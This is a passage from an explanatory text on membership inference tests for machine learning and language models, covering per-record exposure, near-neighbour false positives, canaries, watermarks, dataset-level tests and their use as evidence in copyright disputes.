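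With LiRA's usual pooled threshold, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4%. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9% with a threshold set for that image alone. Exposure fell quickly after that, and the TPR for the 500 most exposed images together was 63%. Many of the most exposed images had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or were unusual or ambiguous, such as a boat on land or a bird on a car.

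Both a flag and the lack of one are therefore much stronger evidence about the most exposed image than the average rates imply. A flag multiplies the odds that the image was in the training data by 999 instead of 40. The lack of a flag divides those odds by about 1,000, whereas at the average TPR of 4% it would lower them by only about 4%. A developer could use a negative result as good evidence that such a record was not in the training data.

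Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 25,000 members in the training set, this raises the true-positive rate by at most 0.004 percentage points at any false-positive rate, so a standard evaluation would make the defence look almost perfectly private. Adding more protected people to the dataset would make it look even better, although the one person would remain just as exposed.

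They recommend measuring the most exposed records instead. Training 20,000 models takes too much compute for most audits, so they train 64 and add each of 500 canaries, here images with random wrong labels, to the training data of half of them. Pooling the canaries gives about 16,000 non-member scores, enough to roughly measure an FPR of 0.1%, and approximates the ROC curve of the most exposed image. With suitable canaries and stronger tests, they found about ten times as much leakage from five privacy defences as earlier evaluations had reported. But an auditor can't use a canary's TPR for an ordinary disputed record, which may be much harder to detect.

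In August 2026, Knolle and colleagues published *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* in *Nature*. According to Jälkö and colleagues, it also shows that single records can be much more vulnerable than the population average. Knolle and colleagues proposed reporting a separate AUC for each record, calculated from the two fitted bell curves:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where μ_in and σ_in describe the record's scores on models trained with it. For the three invented photographs used earlier to explain LiRA, this gives 0.997 for the mislabelled one, 0.97 for the unusual one and 0.65 for the easy one.

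Estimating a record's AUC takes fewer shadow models than estimating its TPR at a low FPR, because AUC depends less on the tail. Jälkö and colleagues think that AUC captures the risk to the most exposed people well but may miss leaks that happen rarely. AUC does not measure how often the test would falsely flag the record at a given threshold, so an accuser still needs the record's own FPR.

### Near neighbours

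In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) argue that membership tests often flag non-members that resemble a member, something like its twins. They imagine a trial in which an auditor gives the judge a list of flagged records and proof that the test's average false-positive rate is low. The developer responds with similar records that everybody agrees were not in the training data, perhaps because they appeared only after training. If the test flags many of these too, the judge dismisses the case.

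To find such records, Rezaei and Liu started with the members that had the highest scores. For CIFAR-10, they searched CINIC, a larger collection of similar images, for the nearest images with the same label. They counted two images as near if the target model's last internal layer represented them similarly. They also used SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers that includes a large set of extra images. The table gives the FPR at the strictest threshold they report, with approximate rates for neighbours calculated from their published ratios:

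| Target model | LiRA, ordinary non-members | LiRA, neighbours | Lauren Watson's test, ordinary non-members | Lauren Watson's test, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 1.283% | 4.0% | 0.142% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.034% | 1.1% | 0.003% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.011% | 1.1% | 0.029% | 3.4% |

LiRA's FPR was 3 to 103 times as high for neighbours. The FPR of Lauren Watson and colleagues' test on LeNet, a small image classifier, was 1,842 times as high. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so an FPR of 0.003% means at most one or two false positives.

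The largest increases, up to nearly 6,000 times, came from images that Rezaei and Liu generated with another model or altered so that the target model would represent them like members. A developer could therefore construct images to fool a test, but these results are less relevant to a disputed photograph that somebody took without the model in mind.

Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which exact record was in the training data. The results for natural neighbours only partly support this, since LiRA left at least 96% of them unflagged. Closer neighbours might be flagged more often, because Rezaei and Liu used the nearest available image even if it was not very close. The target models were also weak, with accuracies of 58% and 75% on new CIFAR-10 images, so the figures may not apply to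 more accurate models.

Rezaei and Liu compare standard membership evaluations with closed-set studies of firearm examiners, in which the gun that fired the ammunition is always among those the examiner sees. They cite a false-positive rate of 0.02% for examiners in closed-set work and 1.5% in a study without this condition. They argue that membership evaluations are similarly easy because every exact member is present, and that replacing members with near neighbours would raise the false-positive rate.

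The comparison is a useful warning about easy test conditions, but the two kinds of test are easy for different reasons. An examiner who knows that the right gun is present can rule out the others and choose the best match. A membership test with a fixed threshold scores each record separately, so including the true members doesn't make it less likely to flag non-members. Its FPR rises because the new non-members resemble training records more closely.

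### When a near neighbour is a serious alternative

A high score is weaker evidence that a particular record was in the training data if the developer might have used a similar record instead. Suppose the score follows N(3,1) if the disputed record was in the training data, N(2,1) if only a similar record was, and N(0,1) if neither was. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% if neither record was used, but about 14% if only the similar one was.

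Now suppose that the score is 4. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely it is that the developer used the neighbour, assuming that it did not use the disputed record:

| Chance that the developer used the neighbour | Likelihood ratio for the disputed record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,810 |
| 1% | 360 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 50% | 8.9 |
| 100% | 4.5 |

Even a 1% chance reduces the ratio by a factor of five. A private letter with no close copies could be near the top of the table, but a news article that appears on many websites could be near the bottom, because a developer who did not copy it from the publisher may well have copied it from somewhere else.

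The objection is weaker if the only alternative is the same training data without the disputed record. For example, a company might disclose all its other training data to a regulator who is checking whether it removed one patient's scan. Any similar scans are then present under both hypotheses. If the tester trains every shadow model on them, the non-member curve already accounts for their effect. The test may find fewer members, because the similar scans have already produced much of the effect that the disputed scan would have, but its FPR can still be correct. An outsider usually doesn't know a deployed model's other training data, so the null hypothesis is harder to define.

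Rezaei and Liu allow for this difference. They suggest using membership tests to guide an investigation or where other evidence rules out similar records, and making claims about groups of records. In face recognition, for example, an image's nearest neighbours may be other photographs of the same person. A test that can't tell which photograph the developer used might still show that the developer used photographs of that person.

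### Relatives and ancestry in DNA pools

The same problem arose with the 2008 test by Nils Homer and colleagues for finding a person in a pool of DNA. Their test uses many genetic markers, which are places where people's DNA commonly differs. At each marker, it compares the person's DNA with how common one variant is in the pool and in a reference group. If y is the share of the person's two copies that carry the variant, the marker's score is

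|y − frequency in the reference group| − |y − frequency in the pool|.

A positive score means the person is closer to the pool. One person barely changes the frequencies in a pool of 1,000, but the small differences add up over many thousands of markers.

In 2009, Sriram Sankararaman and colleagues analysed the likelihood ratio test for this problem. With m independent markers and n people in the pool, the test is about as powerful as one between two bell curves √(m/n) standard deviations apart. For a pool of 1,000 people and 9,000 markers, this separation, d, is 3, which gives a TPR of 46% at an FPR of 0.1%.

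The false-positive rate is much higher for relatives of people in the pool. An absent sibling of a member scores about half as high as a member on average, because siblings share about half of their genetic variation. With 36,000 markers, members' scores average 6 and their absent siblings' scores average 3, so a threshold of 3.09 would wrongly flag an absent sibling about 46% of the time. An absent identical twin would get the same score as the twin in the pool.

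A poorly chosen reference group can cause false positives even for people with no relatives in the pool. Also in 2009, Rosemary Braun and colleagues tested Homer's method on publicly available DNA data and found that its actual FPR was considerably higher than people had believed. This was because non-members' scores depend heavily on the method's assumptions that the person, the pool and the reference group come from the same population, and that the markers are independent. If the person's ancestry is closer to the pool's than to the reference group's, the score tends to be positive whether or not the person is in the pool.

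Using more markers makes this error worse. Suppose a mismatch in ancestry raises a non-member's average score at each marker by 1% of a standard deviation. With 50,000 independent markers, the total score rises by 2.2 standard deviations, and a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% has an FPR of 20% for that person. With 500,000 markers, the total rises by 7.1 standard deviations, and the test flags the person almost every time.

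## Can an outsider measure the false-positive rate on someone else's model?

A publisher who suspects that a commercial language model was trained on its articles can usually send the model questions, but can't see the training data or run the training program. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody in this position can measure the false-positive rate (FPR) of a membership test. They conclude that such a test can't prove that a developer used a particular piece of ordinary data.

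### One model and no way to retrain it

The FPR for a disputed article is defined over all the models that training without it might have produced, so measuring it requires many models trained the same way but without the article. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and even somebody who knew both could rarely afford to retrain a large language model.

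Testers often estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other articles that the developer can't have used and counting the flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this estimate is badly wrong. Suppose that a model trained without the disputed article has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, each with probability one half, depending on the training run. On every other article outside the training data, the loss is always 1. The test flags an article if its loss is below 0.5.

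A tester runs the test on 10,000 other articles and sees no false positives, so the rule of three puts the false-positive rate (FPR) below 0.03%. But if the model were retrained many times without the disputed article, the test would still flag that article half the time, so the FPR for that article is 50%. Testing a million more articles would not reveal this, because none of them behaves like the disputed one.

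The OLMo 2 1B experiment offers some evidence of how common such articles are. Banaei and colleagues compared two official runs of the same training stage, which used the same data in a different order. For documents outside the training data, the difference between the runs in average loss per token had a standard deviation of 0.0075. A single appearance in training lowered a document's loss by 0.0221 on average, about three times as much. So for a typical document, training order affects the loss less than membership does. But two runs can't show how many documents are exceptions, and at an FPR of 0.1%, exceptions matter even if they are only one document in a thousand.

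The rest of the training data mattered much more. Inserting thousands of documents also lowered the loss on the similar documents that the researchers had left out, by an average of 0.0243 (standard deviation 0.0286), though some of this variation may have come from the hardware. For an outsider, not knowing what else the developer used may be a bigger problem than an unlucky training run.

### Known non-members and what is wrong with them

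The easiest non-members to find are texts published after the model's cutoff date, the last date from which its developer says it collected data. But these texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to membership. They mention later events, and their topics and style may have changed. In 2024, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed that simple classifiers could separate the supposed members from the non-members in several published benchmarks without using the model, and did so better than the best reported membership tests.

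Without this difference, the tests do little better than chance. Banaei and colleagues paired documents matched by source, length and difficulty. On these pairs, tests that used only the target model had an AUC of at most 0.566, and none found more than 1.6% of members at an FPR of 1%.

Other researchers look for non-members that resemble the disputed text more closely. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues took scientific papers posted in the month before the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and compared them with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that this deals with the difference between the groups, but see other problems:

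- It works only for texts published shortly before the cutoff, and only for sources that publish regularly and change slowly.
- The official cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include material from after the stated date, so some "non-members" may be members.
- The developer may have copied the source months earlier, in which case none of the papers from the last month before the cutoff are members. The texts that a model remembers best are also likely to be older ones, because websites have had time to copy them.

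A publisher could instead use unpublished drafts, as Pratyush Maini and colleagues suggest. A much lower loss on the published article than on drafts that could equally well have been published suggests that the model was trained on the article, although the final version is usually more polished, which may lower its loss even without training.

Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that the books could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. Suppose a developer removes every passage of the books from its training data and trains a model only on sources such as Wikipedia. The model will still assign a higher probability to a page about Harry Potter than to the same page with the name changed to Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often. To measure the false-positive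 rate correctly, a tester would have to replace the name everywhere on the web, work out how popular culture would have differed, and retrain the model.

The false-discovery methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues offer formal guarantees, but they also depend on known non-members, so a tester has to justify the choice of non-members before relying on the guarantee. *RepoMark* (2025), which proposes a way to mark code, makes a similar point about membership tests in general. A researcher who knows which records are members can set a threshold for a chosen false discovery rate, but an auditor without this information can't guarantee that rate.

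### When the auditor has the training code

Zhang and colleagues' argument does not apply to someone who controls the training. They consider membership tests sound for evaluating privacy defences and auditing differential privacy, because researchers doing this work can train models with and without a record. A developer or regulator with the data and the training program could do the same.

A regulator with access to the training data could also search it for the record, which is cheaper and more reliable than a test. A test is more useful if the developer no longer has the data, or if the regulator doubts that the developer handed over all of it. But if the developer did withhold data, any models the regulator trains for comparison will be missing it too.

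Measuring the false-positive rate is expensive even with full access, because counting false positives for a single record requires training thousands of models. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the main training of OLMo 2 1B even once, though it is a small model by current standards. They repeated only a later stage, which used 50 billion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

Even with access, the test may not find much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on text from the web, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million texts, so members and non-members came from the same source.

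When the models saw each text once and the amount of data suited their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. A model with 85 million weights had the highest AUC and one with 489 million had the lowest, so the AUC didn't rise steadily with size. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Training a model with 140 million weights on the same texts ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last, but at very low FPRs the test found fewer members after the later passes.

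Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for another model of that size and found that 713 were members and 287 were not. Because half of the pool were members, ranking in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. With a prior of 10%, a text in that group would have about a 22% probability of being a member. The final version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, adds that training randomness makes many decisions about single texts statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

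Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows how much each kind of access is worth. Their main test subtracts a document's loss on the target model from its loss on a comparison model:

| Comparison model | Who could have it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The public version from just before the training stage | Anyone | 0.603 |
| A run with the same data in a different order | Someone with the full recipe | 0.745 |
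| A near-identical run without the inserted documents | Nobody outside the experiment | 0.767 |

The full recipe gives nearly all the benefit of the ideal comparison. With the full recipe, though, the test still finds only 3.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, about as few as with the ideal comparison.

Some texts are much easier to detect than others. With the ideal comparison model and a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at an FPR of 1%, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The TPR for papers rose with repetition, to 14% for those that appeared twice in training, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times. These rates are rough because each threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring papers among about 100 non-members.

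### A canary with a provable false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test whose FPR an outsider can calculate. The owner prepares a set X of possible strings, draws one of them at random, and publishes it along with the real text. A string planted in this way is called a canary. Later, the owner measures the model's loss on every string in X and ranks them, with rank 1 for the lowest loss. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced this kind of ranking in 2019. The test says "member" if the published canary has a rank of k or better. If |X| is the number of strings in the set, then

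FPR ≤ k / |X|.

To prove this, suppose that the published string did not influence the training, and take any model f that the developer might have produced. This model puts the strings in some order, in which at most k of them can have a rank of k or better. (Tied strings all get the worst rank in the tie.) The owner drew the canary x uniformly and independently of the model, so the chance of having drawn one of those k strings is at most k / |X|. Averaging over all the models that training might have produced gives

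FPR = average over f of Pr(rank of x ≤ k) ≤ k / |X|.

The limit on the false-positive rate is the same for every model, so the owner doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or on what data. The proof relies on a random draw that the owner made, not on the randomness of training, which an outsider can't repeat.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to each article. There are a billion possible numbers, so if the model has its lowest loss on the one in the article, the FPR is at most one in a billion. For an FPR of 0.1%, the number only has to be among the million with the lowest loss. Scoring a billion numbers may take too much computation, but the publisher can draw 9,999 alternatives at random. If the model did not train on the true number, that number has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having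 the lowest loss.

This also deals with the unlucky training run. Suppose X has 1,000 strings and one of them gets the lowest loss in half of all training runs, whether or not the developer used it. An owner who drew this string would have a 50% chance of making a false accusation. But the chance of drawing it is only 1 in 1,000, and the other strings rank first less often as a result, so the FPR over both the draw and the training is still at most 0.1%. This FPR is an average over strings, which is the right figure here because the owner picked the string at random.

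The proof requires that the string was drawn at random, and the owner has to be able to show this afterwards. Otherwise, somebody could query the model first, choose a string with a low loss and claim to have published it. A sensible precaution is to deposit the set and the chosen string with a third party before publication.

The canary must also not affect other material in the training data. The name Harry Potter fails this condition, but a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code probably meets it, because only a program is likely to read it. If another site copies the article with its number, the test may detect the copy. A positive result would then show that the number reached the training data, but not that the developer took it from the publisher's own page.

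Canaries don't help with articles the publisher has already released without them. The developer may remove the strings before training, or the model may learn too little from a string that appears only once. These two problems make a negative result weak evidence that the articles weren't used in training, but they don't raise the FPR.

A publisher with many articles can combine their canaries. Suppose each of 100 articles carries its own separately drawn number. If none of the numbers influenced the training, each has at most a 50% chance of ranking in the better half of its alternatives, and the chance that 70 or more do so is at most about 0.004%. This calculation is valid because the draws were independent and the model had no part in them, unlike the cases in earlier sections where many scores from one model could not safely be treated as independent trials.

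### Watermarks and verbatim extraction

A watermark spreads a similar random choice through the whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide all tokens into a green list and a red list, then words the text to include slightly more green tokens than usual. Readers don't notice, but a model that trains on enough of this text learns to favor green tokens too. The tester asks the model to write something and counts the green tokens. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that would be expected to have about nine has 28. The chance of this happening without the key is about 7 in 100 trillion.

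The calculation is valid only if the green tokens come from the model's training. A tester who puts watermarked text in the prompt has to make sure the model isn't copying from it.

Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected the use of watermarked text when it made up as little as 5% of the training data. Few publishers could supply 5% of the data for a large language model, but a fine-tuning dataset might easily contain that much marked text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) addresses fine-tuning, the easier case. Its method has a provable limit on the FPR, and it reliably detected fine-tuning on the marked data in tests with four language models and three benchmark datasets. It could still detect a dataset when the model had trained on only part of it, or when the wording had been lightly changed. This kind of watermark shows that the developer used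 marked text, but it doesn't identify which document.

Verbatim extraction needs no preparation. The tester gives the model a short prompt and gets back a long passage of the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If P is the set of prompts the tester tried and U is the set of plausible continuations, all about equally likely beforehand, then roughly

FPR ≤ |P| / |U|.

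If the passage has 50 tokens and each could plausibly have been one of two, there are about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, and the FPR after trying 10,000 prompts is about one in 100 billion. But if the prompt is "1 2 3 4", a continuation of "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. It also proves nothing if the model repeats a string from the prompt. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, so the formula is mainly useful for showing why the passage should be long and unpredictable and the prompt short.

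A long extracted passage is very strong evidence that the model trained on that wording, but the wording may have come from a quotation or another site's copy. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* likewise concludes that a positive score from the model alone is not valid proof of an individual copyright claim.

Extraction also misses most members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 members among their top 1,000 texts and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. A tester would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest text.

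### Tests on whole collections

A publisher may care less about one article than about whether the developer used its archive. Pooling the evidence makes this much easier to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs, the inserted document's score exceeded its partner's by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Averaging n pairs divides the random variation by √n, so the average difference lies about 0.71 × √n standard errors above zero. A test with an FPR of 5% requires 1.64 standard errors, and finding a real effect 80% of the time requires another 0.84. This gives

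n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2,

or 13 pairs. By the same formula, an FPR of 0.1% takes about 31 pairs. These figures use the ideal comparison model. At an FPR of 5%, the run with a different data order needs 14 pairs, and the public version from before the training stage needs 87.

Banaei and colleagues used the official recipe to turn both language models into chatbots, and 89% of the average difference remained after this further training.

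However, averaging removes random variation but not bias. The inserted documents were mostly scientific papers, and they made the model better at scientific papers in general. When the researchers compared 13 papers they had not inserted with StackExchange posts they had not inserted either, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would make this error more certain. The coin flips prevented it within the matched pairs, but a publisher that compares its archive with somebody else's articles has not randomized anything. It could prepare pairs of articles and publish one from each pair at random, but half of its work would remain unpublished.

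*Uncovering the Tells* (November 2026) tests whole datasets without any comparison model and partly answers the objection that an outsider has only one model. Its researchers took 11 language models and set the threshold for each one using only the other ten, so that the test flagged at most 5% of the datasets that those ten had not trained on. They then applied the threshold to the model they had left out. Across all 11 models, the test wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen datasets (5.0%) and detected 116 of the 129 that the models had trained on. Other tests that used only the models' answers detected at most 51 of the 129.

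Six of the nine false positives came from one collection, patent_2025. With 11 models, this collection can account for at most 11 of the 179 trials, so the test flagged it on more than half of the models that had not trained on it. The FPR across the remaining trials was below 2%. An owner of similar patents who relied on the 5% average would badly underestimate the risk of a false accusation.

### The O'Reilly study and the courts

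In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) made one of the best-known accusations based on a membership test. They examined whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical book publisher that O'Reilly founded. Parts of each book are free to read online, and the rest is behind a paywall. OpenAI had no licence for the books.

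The researchers used a test called DE-COP, which works like a multiple-choice exam. The model sees a paragraph from a book next to three paraphrases written by another model, and has to pick the original. The researchers repeated this with the options in all 24 orders and averaged the share of right answers over all the paragraphs in a book. They compared books published before the model's cutoff with books published after it.

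GPT-4o's AUC, measured using 24 books, was 0.82 on the paywalled text (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.96) and 0.64 on the free text (0.36 to 0.93). The older GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller GPT-4o Mini had AUCs close to chance on the paywalled text, at 0.54 and 0.56 respectively.

DE-COP is less sensitive to changes in language over time than a plain loss threshold, because it compares each paragraph only with paraphrases of itself. If older books were easier to recognize, GPT-4o Mini should also have done better on them, since it has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, although a smaller model might also recognize less. Rosenblat and colleagues call the results preliminary and describe what they found as recognition, which is evidence of training but doesn't prove it.

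The study supports a claim about the older books as a group much better than a claim about any one of them. The AUC means that a random older book scored higher than a random newer one 82% of the time. To accuse OpenAI of using a particular book, the researchers would need an FPR, which they could estimate only from the newer books because those are the only non-members. Even if 23 of the 24 books had been newer and the test had flagged none of them, the 95% upper limit on the FPR would be about 12%.

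The real number was probably much smaller, because the newer books supplied only 18% of the paragraphs. If every book supplied a similar number, about four were newer, and finding no false positives among four books would leave an upper limit of 53% on the false-positive rate. Counting the 1,977 newer paragraphs instead wouldn't solve this, because paragraphs from the same book are not independent. The researchers also found that two of their supposedly unseen books were contaminated, an example of the uncertainty about non-members that Zhang and colleagues warned of.

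Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence may consider a technique's known or potential error rate. Membership tests seem to have played little part in copyright cases so far. According to Zhang and colleagues, accusers have usually relied on extraction, as the *New York Times* did when it sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT could reproduce. Some authors instead pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but it might have learned to do that from Wikipedia.

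In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court ruled in 2025 that Anthropic had not broken copyright law by training on books. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model. They expect technical evidence to matter more when the developer admits nothing, but they found that rewording the training data can weaken the signal that membership tests rely on. Rosenblat and colleagues see the tests instead as a way to pressure developers to negotiate licences.
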